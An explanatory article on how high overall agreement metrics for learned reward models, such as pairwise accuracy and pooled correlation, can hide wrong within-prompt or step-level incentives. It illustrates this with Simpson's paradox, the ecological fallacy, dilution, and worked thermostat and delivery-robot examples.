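# How High Overall Agreement Can Hide Wrong Local Incentives in Learned Reward Functions

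## What does it mean for a learned reward to agree with the intended one?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, a reward function turns what happens into a number, and training makes the actions that lead to high numbers more frequent. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. For most of what people want from a robot or a chatbot, nobody knows how to write the reward down, so designers collect human judgments and fit a function to them, called a learned reward function. When it scores a language model's output, people usually call it a reward model.

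Designers want to know how closely the learned reward matches the intended reward, the one that would express what they want. In experiments, a known function or a trusted scorer stands in for the intended reward. Designers usually measure the match with a single number, such as the share of human judgments that the learned reward reproduces. But a system trained on the reward faces particular choices one at a time, and the learned reward can be systematically wrong about those choices even when the overall number is high.

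### States, actions and returns

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the basic terms with a thermostat that should hold a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature. The action is to switch the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that picks the action in each state, such as "on below 70, off otherwise". In general, a policy gives each available action a probability. The room warms or cools at a rate set by physics, which the policy can't control.

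A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from one run. Suppose the heater stays on while the room passes through 66, 67, 68 and 69 degrees. The rewards along the way are 0, 0, 1 and 1. Their sum is the return, though researchers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, write the return of a trajectory τ under a reward function R as

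$$g(\tau;R)=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}),$$

where s and a are the state and the action at step t. Without discounting (γ = 1) the run above has a return of 2. With γ = 0.9 it has a return of 0.81 + 0.73 = 1.54, because the good steps come late. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, and the expected return from a given state onward is the value of that state.

Language models fit this scheme in a simplified form. In the standard setup, as Lambert describes it, the prompt is the state and the whole answer is a single action. The answer does not determine the next prompt, so there is no later reward to discount, and one score covers the whole answer. Process reward models instead score each reasoning step. Users then have to combine the step scores, and Lambert lists the mean, the minimum and a weighted sum that favors later steps as ways to do this.

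### Fitting a reward to comparisons

People are often better at saying which of two things they prefer than at putting a number on either. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) based the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* on this. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better. People could also call the two clips equal or decline to compare them. Pairs they declined to compare were left out of the data.

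To get from such choices to a reward function, the method borrows the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise preferences. Each step of a clip σ gets a learned reward r̂, the step rewards add up to a total for the clip, and the totals determine how likely a person is to prefer clip 1:

$$\hat P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t)}$$

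The o stands for observation, meaning what the system can see of the state. The probability depends only on the difference between the two totals. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the probability that one will beat the other.

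Fitting means adjusting r̂ until the predicted probabilities match the labels, which the method does by minimizing the cross-entropy loss

$$\mathrm{loss}(\hat r)=-\sum_{\text{pairs}}\Big[\mu\log p+(1-\mu)\log(1-p)\Big],$$

where p is the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1. The label μ is 1 if the person chose the first clip, 0 if they chose the second, and one half for a tie. A difference of 2 adds about 0.13 to the loss if it is in the right direction and about 2.13 if it is in the wrong one, so confident mistakes dominate the loss. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, since people make mistakes even when one clip is far better. Nearly a decade later, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* still treats the summed model and its loss as the standard framework.

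The person in this procedure never labels individual steps. The data constrain the step rewards only through their sums, so the fit divides credit among the steps without direct evidence of how much each should get.

For language models the formula is simpler. An annotator sees a prompt x with two answers, and marks one as chosen (y_c) and the other as rejected (y_r). The model gives each answer one score r, and

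$$P(y_c\succ y_r\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),\qquad \mathrm{loss}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where σ now denotes the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so the loss depends only on score differences within a prompt. If we add 10 to a fitted reward model's score for every answer to one prompt, and 3 for every answer to another, those differences and the loss stay the same. The labels therefore determine how answers to the same prompt compare, but not how high one prompt's scores are relative to another's. In a trained model, those relative levels are a by-product of the network and its training.

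Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of clips that generally began in different states, so a person's choice could reflect a better starting situation as well as better behavior. They note that this complicates the interpretation of the comparisons. The comparisons mainly leave the overall level of the rewards undetermined, which they handled by rescaling the learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation.

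### The usual checks

The most common check is pairwise accuracy on held-out data. Designers set aside some comparisons before fitting, then count how often the learned reward gives the higher score to the option people preferred. Christiano and colleagues held out 1/e of the comparisons, about 37%, for each network they fitted. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) also start by checking accuracy on unseen pairs of trajectories, which rules out ordinary failures such as too little data or too small a network.

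In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) define a slightly more general version, ranking accuracy, as the share of examples in which the preferred answer scores above every rejected answer to the same prompt. With one rejected answer, this is pairwise accuracy. They say a main reason for its popularity is that it requires only preference labels, and nobody has direct access to the intended reward. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for reward models on legal preferences, keeps pairwise accuracy as its primary metric.

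Benchmarks differ in how many answers they compare and how they average the results. Random guessing gets 50% on pairs, but *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses one correct answer and three wrong ones, which lowers the chance level to 25%. *RMGAP* (2026) reports both pairwise accuracy and best-of-N accuracy, where ranking a single wrong answer above the preferred one fails the whole example. *RewardBench 2* computes a score for each of six domains and takes the unweighted mean. The original RewardBench, according to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), takes a weighted average within each category and then averages across categories. Accuracy also ignores margins, so a preferred answer that scores slightly higher than the alternatives counts as much as one that scores far higher.

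When people or a trusted model have given ratings and not just choices, the natural check is a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together along a straight line. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) describes the common practice of pooling all answers to all prompts and computing one global correlation between scores and reference labels. The alternative is the within-prompt correlation, which is computed after subtracting each prompt's average score from its scores and its average label from its labels. Adding 10 to every score for one prompt and 3 to every score for another, as above, can change the global correlation a great deal but has no effect on the within-prompt correlation.

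For trajectories, the corresponding measure is the correlation of returns. Gleave and colleagues sample a set of trajectories, compute each one's return under both reward functions, and take the correlation ρ of the two lists. They turn it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 when the returns are perfectly correlated and 1 when they are perfectly anticorrelated. The rationale is that two rewards have the same optimal policies if one return is always a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The distance depends on which trajectories are sampled, and more generally on the coverage distribution, which is the distribution of situations used to compare the two rewards.

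Instead of comparing scores, one can train a policy on the learned reward and measure its regret, which is the intended return it loses relative to the best possible policy. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object to relying on this because it takes a lot of computation and because a bad outcome could come from either the reward or the training. They also object to relying on test sets, because a test set checks the reward only on the kind of data it contains, and optimizing a policy necessarily shifts the data.

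### Picking answers and training policies

People use reward models in two main ways. The simpler is best-of-n selection, which means sampling n answers to one prompt, scoring them all, and keeping the one with the highest score. In a worked example by Lambert, the four answers to the first prompt score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The first answer wins, and it would still win if all four scores were 10 points higher, because only the order of the answers within the prompt matters.

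Lambert's example also includes a case where reward levels between prompts matter. In a related method called rejection sampling, designers train the language model further on the top-scoring answers, which they can choose prompt by prompt or from one pooled list. With five prompts and four answers each, choosing by prompt keeps one answer to every prompt. Choosing the top five from the pool keeps two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose best answer scores only 0.6. The pooled version therefore depends on reward levels between prompts, which pairwise labels do not determine.

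The second use is reinforcement learning. Policy gradient methods, the family that dominates for language models, sample an answer y from the policy π and then adjust the policy's parameters in proportion to

$$\big(r(x,y)-b(x)\big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x).$$

The gradient term is the direction that makes this answer more likely, and the factor in front sets how far to move and whether to move toward the answer or away from it. The baseline b(x) can be any number that depends on the prompt alone. It has no effect on the average update, because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1 whatever the parameters are:

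$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,b(x)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)=b(x)\,\nabla\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)=b(x)\,\nabla 1=0.$$

By the same algebra, adding a constant to the reward for every answer to a prompt doesn't change the average update either. The reward affects that update only through the advantage, the amount by which an answer's reward exceeds the policy's average reward on that prompt.

Some algorithms build this in. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples several answers to a prompt and subtracts a baseline from each answer's score, equal to the average score of the other answers. For the four scores above, the resulting advantages are about +0.37, −0.17, +0.10 and −0.30. Raising all four scores by 10 leaves the advantages unchanged. Unlike best-of-n selection, this kind of training depends on the size of the gaps between scores, not just their order.

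When a task has more than one step, actions in a state are compared by all the reward that follows them, not just the immediate reward. At 66 degrees, the thermostat gets no immediate reward whether the heater is on or off, but turning it on leads to 68 degrees sooner. A learned reward that is wrong about later states can therefore distort the current choice. Some differences between rewards don't affect which actions are optimal. For example, potential shaping adds a difference of state values to each step's reward without changing the optimal choices.

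### Aggregate and local agreement

Aggregate agreement is agreement between the learned and intended rewards measured on totals, averages or pooled data, as in global correlation and correlation of returns. Local agreement is agreement on the comparisons within one decision, either between the answers to one prompt or between the actions available in one state, with later rewards included. Both uses of a reward depend on local agreement, except in unusual cases like the pooled list.

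Pairwise accuracy is built from local comparisons, each between answers to the same prompt, but the published figure is an average over many prompts. A learned reward with 90% accuracy might make occasional mistakes on all kinds of prompts, or it might be wrong about every prompt of one kind and right about the rest.

A learned reward for the thermostat could agree closely with the intended one across runs without agreeing on which action is better. Suppose the learned reward depends only on the weather and is higher on mild days. The room stays near 70 degrees on mild days whatever the heater does, and often does not on freezing days, so the returns under the two rewards could correlate well over a year of runs. But the heater doesn't affect the weather, so the learned reward makes "on" and "off" equally good in every state, and a policy trained on it has no incentive to heat the room. The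 same can happen in other settings because the covariance of pooled scores is the sum of a between-group part and a within-group part, and the between-group part can be large even when the within-group part is zero.

Days are only one of the things pooled in practice. A return adds up rewards across time steps, so a preference between two trajectories compares two sums. An accuracy figure or a global correlation pools prompts that differ in topic and difficulty. A single score for an answer combines criteria such as correctness, tone and safety, which is why *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tests reward models on separate dimensions of preference. A dataset of labels usually combines several raters, so fitting to it produces one reward function even where the raters disagreed.

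## How can overall agreement be high when agreement inside each group is poor?

Suppose a reward model scores two answers to each of two prompts, with these results:

| | Intended score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, answer A | 8 | 9 |
| Prompt 1, answer B | 9 | 8 |
| Prompt 2, answer C | 1 | 2 |
| Prompt 2, answer D | 2 | 1 |

The model ranks both pairs backwards, even though the correlation between the two columns is 0.96, which most designers would take as a sign of an excellent reward model. Best-of-n selection would pick A and C, for an average intended score of 4.5. Picking at random would average 5.

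### Two sources of covariance

A correlation is a rescaled covariance. To get the covariance of two sets of scores, take each answer's distance from the mean on both scores, multiply the two distances, and average the products over all the answers. When the answers come in groups, the law of total covariance splits the result into two terms. With S for the learned score, O for the intended score and X for the prompt,

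$$\mathrm{Cov}(S,O)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}\big(E[S\mid X],\,E[O\mid X]\big)}_{\text{between prompts}}+\underbrace{E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(S,O\mid X)\big]}_{\text{within prompts}}$$

E[S | X] is the average learned score of the answers to a prompt. The between-prompt term is large when prompts with high average learned scores also have high average intended scores. The within-prompt term is the covariance between learned and intended scores among answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. It is positive when the learned reward tends to give higher scores to better answers to the same prompt.

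We can prove the law by writing an answer's difference from the overall mean as its prompt mean's difference from the overall mean plus the answer's difference from its prompt mean. Multiplying these sums for S and O gives four products. Two of them multiply a prompt mean's difference by an answer's difference. Each of these adds up to zero over a prompt's answers, because the answers' differences from their prompt mean add up to zero. The other two products give the two terms of the law.

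In the example, both columns have a mean of 5, and the prompt means are 8.5 and 1.5 in both columns:

| Answer | Intended, from mean | Learned, from mean | Product | Between-prompt part | Within-prompt part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +4 | 12 | 3.5 × 3.5 = 12.25 | −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25 |
| B | +4 | +3 | 12 | 12.25 | −0.25 |
| C | −4 | −3 | 12 | 12.25 | −0.25 |
| D | −3 | −4 | 12 | 12.25 | −0.25 |
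| Sum | | | 48 | 49 | −1 |

The squared deviations from the mean add up to 50 in each column, and the products of the paired deviations add up to 48, so the pooled correlation is 48/50 = 0.96. Differences between prompts contribute 49 to each of these sums. Differences within prompts contribute 1 to the sums of squares and −1 to the sum of products, so the within-prompt correlation is −1/1 = −1, the worst possible value.

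In general, if b is the share of a score's variance that lies between prompts,

$$r=\sqrt{b_S\,b_O}\;r_{\text{between}}+\sqrt{(1-b_S)(1-b_O)}\;r_{\text{within}}$$

The pooled correlation here is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−1) = 0.96. If the model had ranked both pairs correctly, it would have been 1.00, so going from the worst possible ranking of the pairs to the best would raise the pooled correlation by only 0.04.

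A reward model agrees with human ratings between prompts mostly by predicting which prompts get good answers. Nearly every system answers an easy arithmetic question well and an obscure historical one badly, so a reward model that measured only the difficulty of the question would still partly agree with human ratings. Landesberg points out that anything that raises or lowers all the answers to a prompt together has this effect. The effect can be large. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the scores of an AI judge that Landesberg studied, and 81% of the variance in the reference labels.

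The pooled correlation also depends on which prompts the auditor includes. If the average scores of the two prompts are d points apart and everything else stays the same, the correlation is (d² − 1)/(d² + 1). The model still ranks every pair backwards, but a gap of 3 points gives a correlation of 0.80, the gap of 7 above gives 0.96, and a gap of 20 gives 0.995.

Pooled correlation can also be low when a model picks the better answer for every prompt. Learned scores of 1, 2, 8, 9 produce the right pick both times, but their pooled correlation with the intended scores is −0.96. Subtracting 7 from the original model's learned scores for prompt 1 gives 2, 1, 2, 1, which lowers the pooled correlation from 0.96 to −0.14 without changing the model's picks or its training loss on pairwise labels.

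Pairwise accuracy would reveal the original model's failure only if both answers in each pair respond to the same prompt. The model gets 0 of those 2 pairs right, but an auditor who formed pairs from the whole pool would find 4 of 6 correct. With 100 such prompts at well-separated levels, 99.5% of the pooled pairs would be correct, because hardly any would contain two answers to the same prompt.

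### Simpson's paradox

The four-answer example is a case of Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) defines this as an association that emerges, disappears or reverses when a population is divided into subpopulations. Karl Pearson and Udny Yule described the effect around 1900, and in 1951 Edward Simpson discussed how to interpret it.

A well-known medical case comes from Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi*, who compared ways of treating kidney stones. They counted a treatment as a success if after three months the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of patients and percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a keyhole procedure, in 83%. USC Dornsife (2023) gives the breakdown by the size of the stones:

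| | Open surgery | Keyhole procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery did better on both small and large stones but worse overall. According to Bottou, doctors tried to reserve open surgery, which risks complications, for patients with very large stones. As a result, 75% of the open-surgery patients had large stones, compared with 23% of the others, and large stones are harder to treat with either method. *Simpson’s Paradox is suppression, but Lord’s Paradox is neither* reports that the success rate differed by 16 percentage points between small and large stones but by only 5 between the treatments, so the difference in patients' stone sizes could outweigh the difference in treatments.

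To correct for this, we can estimate how each treatment would have done on the same mix of patients. Of all 700 patients, 51% had small stones. Weighting the success rates by that mix gives 83% for open surgery and 78% for the keyhole procedure. By coincidence, these are the original overall rates with the two treatments swapped.

This kind of reversal requires the grouping variable to be related to both of the other variables. If both treatments go to the same mix of patients, the paradox cannot occur. Likewise, if two reward models judge the same set of pairs, the one that is more accurate on every type of prompt is also more accurate overall. But that model can have the lower overall accuracy when the two are tested on different sets, because its set may contain more hard prompts.

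Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020), in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, found the paradox in tests of recommender systems. Companies often test a new system on feedback that users gave to the old one, which showed some items far more often than others. A very small minority of over-exposed items could reverse a trend that held for most of the data. Jadidinejad and colleagues grouped the feedback by the estimated chance that the old system would show the item, and evaluated new systems within those groups. Their rankings of the systems came closer to the rankings from randomly shown items, by 14% on one dataset and 40% on another. Testing a reward model on a deployed chatbot's logs carries a similar risk, because the chatbot determined which answers people saw.

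A reward with no agreement inside any group, like the weather-based one for the thermostat, is useless for choosing actions even without a complete reversal. Complete reversals were rare in simulations cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, occurring in at most about 3% of randomly generated tables.

### The ecological fallacy

Sometimes an auditor has only group averages and cannot compute the within-group term. Using differences between group averages to infer differences between individuals is called the ecological fallacy. Gelman (2011), in *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics*, quotes a history that traces the name to Selvin in 1958 and the idea back to at least Thorndike in 1939.

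The classic demonstration is *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950), which analyzed the 1930 US census. Among people aged ten and over, 9.9% of the foreign-born were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of the native-born. The correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was 0.118 across individuals. But the correlation between the percentage of people who were foreign-born and the percentage who were illiterate was −0.526 across the 48 states and −0.619 across nine larger regions. Someone who saw only the regional percentages could wrongly conclude that immigrants were more literate than people born in the US.

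State figures show how this came about. R-bloggers' *Open data and ecological fallacy* lists six states from the dataset *forgnlit30*, which covers white residents in the same census. In the state with the smallest share of immigrants (3%), 7.7% of natives were illiterate. In the state with the largest share (19%), 0.3% of natives and 2.9% of immigrants were illiterate. Immigrants there were about ten times as likely as natives to be illiterate, but they lived in a state where almost everyone could read.

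Correlations between group averages tend to be more extreme when the groups are larger. Robinson found that race and illiteracy correlated at 0.203 across individuals, 0.773 across states and 0.946 across regions. Averaging removes most of the variation among individuals and leaves the variation among places. *Bats, bugs, and babies* gives an extreme example, using invented data in which the group means correlate at 0.998 and the individuals at −0.072.

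Auditors of a reward model run into the fallacy when they work with averages per chatbot. Suppose designers compute the average learned score and the average human rating for each of ten chatbots, and the two sets of averages correlate at 0.95. This is decent evidence that the reward model can rank chatbots like those ten. Landesberg likewise thinks global measures may be suitable when the goal is only to compare models across many prompts. But the correlation is poor evidence that the reward model can choose between two answers from the same chatbot, because the averages contain no information about how one chatbot's answers differ from each other.

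Group averages can reveal individual relationships if, roughly, the average behavior of a category of people does not depend on how common that category is where they live (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026, *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*). The paper illustrates a failure of this condition with the 1968 presidential campaign of George Wallace, a segregationist. In North Carolina, Wallace received more votes in counties with more Black residents, although a survey found that only 0.3% of Black voters in the former Confederate states supported him. The condition failed because White voters in North Carolina were more likely to vote for Wallace if they lived in counties with many Black residents.

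The averages alone cannot show whether the condition holds. *Ecological fallacy and covariates* (Gnaldi, Tomaselli and Forcina, 2015) explains that the residuals of a regression on group proportions are always uncorrelated with those proportions, whether or not the estimate is biased. The paper recommends checking against individual data, which for a reward model means the scores for single answers.

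### Dilution

The within-prompt term is itself an average over prompts, so many easy cases can dilute a rare error. Suppose 95% of the pairs in a test set are ordinary and the reward model gets 99% of them right. The other 5% concern drug doses, and the model gets only 20% of those right. The overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.20, or about 95%.

The 95% figure is correct as an average and involves no reversal. Like any average of accuracies, it lies between the lowest and highest group accuracies. A pooled correlation doesn't have to lie between the group correlations. In the four-answer example, it was 0.96 although both groups had a correlation of −1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this more general effect, in which the overall association lies outside the range of the group associations, the amalgamation paradox.

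Because overall accuracy is an average over all pairs, it limits how low accuracy can be in a hidden group. If overall accuracy is a and the group makes up a share w of the pairs, accuracy in that group is at least (a − (1 − w))/w, or zero if that is negative. With 95% overall accuracy, the model must get at least 75% of pairs right in any group that makes up a fifth of the data, but it could get every pair wrong in a group that makes up a twentieth.

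A test set can include easy pairs for good reasons. One of Landesberg's experiments used 7,000 pairs, including 500 controls that compared an ordinary answer with a deliberately unhelpful one. The judge was almost always right about the controls, which inflated its overall result.

Landesberg also applies the law of total covariance to yes-or-no preferences, where the between-prompt term depends on how often the first answer wins on each prompt. If the data always list the larger model's answer first, a judge can partly match the labels by knowing which kinds of prompt the larger model tends to win. Shuffling the order within each pair removes this advantage, because the first answer then wins half the time on every prompt. With shuffled pairs from the same prompt, dilution is the main remaining danger.

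Robinson's data show why one number for all groups may not be enough, even when it describes individuals. In *Revisiting Robinson*, Subramanian, Jones and colleagues (2009) reanalyzed the census figures with a model that allowed states to differ. The associations among individuals became considerably weaker, and illiteracy varied across states far more for some groups than for others. Laws that segregated schools had strong effects, especially on Black residents. Subramanian and colleagues warn of an "individualistic fallacy", in which researchers look only at individuals and neglect the setting.

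The table matches each problem to the audits in which it is most likely:

| Problem | What goes wrong | Where to expect it |
|---|---|---|
| Simpson's paradox | Pooling reverses or creates an association | Global correlation over many prompts; accuracy figures from different test sets |
| Ecological fallacy | Group averages stand in for individual cases | Correlation of average scores per chatbot, topic or benchmark |
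| Dilution | Many easy cases outweigh a few bad ones | Pairwise accuracy; average within-prompt correlation |

### When to split the data

An auditor shouldn't always divide the data as finely as possible. Pearl (2013) explains why in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, using a drug trial with made-up numbers. Overall, 50% of patients who took the drug recovered, compared with 40% of those who didn't. But the recovery rate was lower with the drug than without it among both men (60% versus 70%) and women (20% versus 30%). The drug looks good overall because men recover more often anyway and were more likely to take it. In this example, the drug harms both groups, so doctors shouldn't use it.

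Suppose the same numbers described patients with low or high blood pressure after treatment, instead of men and women, and the drug works partly by lowering blood pressure. Comparing only patients with the same blood pressure would then leave out part of the drug's benefit, so the overall figures, 50% against 40%, would be the right ones to use. The statisticians Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick made the same point in 1981 with an example about plants. No statistical test can determine whether to split the data into groups, because identical data can require opposite decisions depending on what causes what.

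Pearl's rule for when to group by a variable is the back-door criterion. Grouping gives the right answer if the action doesn't affect the variable and if grouping removes every source of association between action and outcome except the action's own effect. In the drug example, a patient's sex meets the criterion, but blood pressure after treatment doesn't. A related theorem explains why reversals seem impossible to most people. An action that makes an outcome more likely in every subgroup also makes it more likely overall, if it doesn't change the subgroups' relative sizes.

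For a chatbot, this makes prompts a good way to group answers. The user chooses the prompt, and the policy's answer can't change it. The length of an answer is different, because the policy chooses it. Consider two groups of two answers:

| | Intended scores | Learned scores |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 8, 9 | 1, 2 |
| Group 2 | 1, 2 | 8, 9 |

This reward model always picks the best answer in best-of-n selection if the groups are two prompts. But if they are the short and long answers to a single prompt, it picks a long answer worth 2 over a short one worth 9. An auditor who compared only answers of equal length would miss the problem, because the model ranks those correctly. How to interpret the numbers at the start of this section also depends on what the groups are. If A and B were short answers and C and D long answers to one prompt, the reward model would pick an answer worth 8 out of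 a possible 9, and the correlation of 0.96 would be a fair description of its performance.

So answers should be grouped by which ones the decision compares. Best-of-n selection compares only answers to the same prompt, but rejection sampling from one pooled list also compares answers to different prompts, so the between-prompt term matters there too.

Whether to compare within groups or overall depends on the question as well as the decision. Dong, Cai and Zhao's *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding* discusses graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, where about 44% of male and 35% of female applicants got in, although most departments showed no significant bias against women. Women's lower rate could come from applying to more selective departments. To find out whether admissions committees discriminated, one should compare applicants to the same department. To find out how an applicant's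 sex affected the chance of admission by any route, including the choice of department, one should use the university-wide figures. Similarly, an auditor should compare answers of equal quality when testing whether a reward model rewards length itself, but not when predicting which answers the policy will end up giving.

Overall and within-group averages can also move in opposite directions when group membership changes over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how average verbal SAT scores in the US rose from 501 to 516 between 1992 and 2002 but fell among students with any given school grade. Schools had become more generous with grades. The best B students moved up to A−, which lowered the average in both groups because they were stronger than the remaining B students but weaker than the existing A− students. The same could happen to an auditor who labels prompts easy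 or hard according to how well the current policy answers them. As training improves the policy, the hard prompts it answers best move into the easy group, where they are the ones it answers worst. The average can then fall in both groups while the policy gets better overall.

Selecting data can create an association between things that are independent. In Pearl's example, someone tosses two independent coins together many times and reports only the results with at least one tail. In those reports, whenever the first coin shows heads, the second must show tails. Similarly, suppose a company shows users only answers that got a high learned score or that a human editor approved. The editor must have approved every low-scoring answer in that set, so the reward model will seem to disagree with the editor more than it does across all answers.

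Pearl considers the paradox resolved, because a diagram of causes shows which grouping to use. Dong and colleagues disagree, describing reversals that arise without any such causal bias, for example from chance, badly chosen aggregate variables, or individuals affecting one another. Chance matters most when groups are small, and an auditor who tries many ways of splitting the data will find some false alarms. Pearl also notes that adding further factors can reverse an association repeatedly. Students who smoke might get higher grades overall, lower grades within each age group, and higher grades again within each combination of age and parental income.

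In tasks with several steps, each action affects later states, so the choice of groups needs particular care. An auditor can safely group actions by the state in which the policy chooses them. Grouping the thermostat's actions by the state they lead to would mean comparing "on" and "off" only when the room ends up equally warm, which ignores the warming that is the reason for turning the heater on.

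## If two rewards give the same totals, can their step rewards still mislead?

A return pools rewards over time, much as a global correlation pools answers over prompts, so two reward functions can agree on the return of every run in a dataset and disagree about every step. A policy that behaves differently from the logged runs can exploit the step errors if they cancel only because of how the system happened to behave in those runs, but no policy can exploit them if they cancel in every possible run.

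### Errors that cancel in the log

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, study agents that see only a total score for each run. They write that total in terms of visit counts. List every kind of step (each combination of a state and an action), and count how often each kind occurs in a run. Without discounting, the return is each count times the reward for that kind of step, added up. For many runs at once,

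$$g = D\,r,$$

where g lists the returns, r lists the step rewards, and D has one row of counts per run. If the learned step rewards are r + e, the learned returns differ from the intended ones by De. All the totals agree exactly when De = 0, and the set of errors e with this property is the null space of D. Any check on totals, whether a correlation, a ranking of runs or a squared error, gives such a reward a perfect score.

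Suppose a delivery robot earns +3 for each handover of a parcel and −1 for each drive, because driving uses up the battery. In every logged run the robot makes one drive per handover. A learned reward has the two values swapped:

| Logged run | Handovers | Drives | Intended return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 | −1 + 3 = 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 12 − 4 = 8 | −4 + 12 = 8 |
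| 3 | 10 | 10 | 30 − 10 = 20 | −10 + 30 = 20 |

The error is −4 for a handover and +4 for a drive. Each row of D has the form (k, k), so the errors add −4k + 4k = 0 to each total. From the log, we can learn only that the two rewards add up to 2.

Driving around without delivering anything gets +3 per step on the learned reward and −1 on the intended one, so ten such steps give +30 and −10. A policy that hands over ten parcels at one address gets −10 on the learned reward and +30 on the intended one. Training on the learned reward therefore favors the worse policy, even though the two rewards gave identical returns in the log.

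Efroni and colleagues note that a policy's expected return is also its expected visit counts times the step rewards. The learned reward's error in a policy's return is therefore those counts times e. This error is zero for any policy whose counts are a weighted combination of rows in the log. The driving policy's counts, (0, 10), are not a multiple of (1, 1), so its error need not be zero.

Even inexact cancellation can mislead an auditor. Suppose the logged runs have between 1 and 10 deliveries, with each number equally likely, and 1% of runs include one extra drive. The learned reward overrates each run with an extra drive by 4, but the correlation of returns is still 0.998.

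Comparisons of equally long clips also don't determine the overall level of the rewards, so a learned reward could be 1 too high at every step. If the policy can affect how long a run lasts, that extra 1 rewards the policy for prolonging the run.

### Potential shaping

Some step errors cancel whatever the policy does. The best-known kind is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It starts with a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to each state, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

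$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a run of T steps, the added terms sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The step into each state in the middle of the run adds that state's discounted potential, and the step out subtracts it, so only the terms for the first and last states remain. If the run never ends, γ is below 1, and Φ is bounded, the last state's term shrinks to zero. Every policy's return then changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), because the policy doesn't choose the state it starts in.

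Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this to potential energy in physics, where the energy needed to get from one point to another doesn't depend on the path. The errors in the delivery log also canceled in pairs, but the robot could break up those pairs by driving without delivering. By contrast, no policy can enter a state without also taking a step from it, if staying put counts as a step.

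Shaping also preserves how the actions in each state compare. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that it lowers the value of a state, and the value of each action in that state, by the same Φ(s), so the advantages stay the same. The step rewards themselves can change drastically, because a large potential can outweigh the original rewards. An auditor who correlated two rewards step by step could therefore find almost no agreement, even though both lead to the same behavior.

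Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping is the only term a designer can safely add to any reward without knowing how actions change the state. Designers usually know something about this, for example that a robot on a grid can't teleport. Jenner and colleagues proved that shaping is still the only safe addition given such partial knowledge. Their main condition is that when a state has several possible successors, different actions could lead to different ones.

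### Which rewards rank all policies alike

If the environment is fully known, a few more changes are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by a combination of three changes:

- potential shaping
- multiplying all rewards by the same positive number
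- redistribution over next states, which changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but keeps their average the same

For example, suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability. A reward of 10 for A and 0 for B is equivalent to a reward of 0 for A and 10 for B, since the action's average reward is 5 either way.

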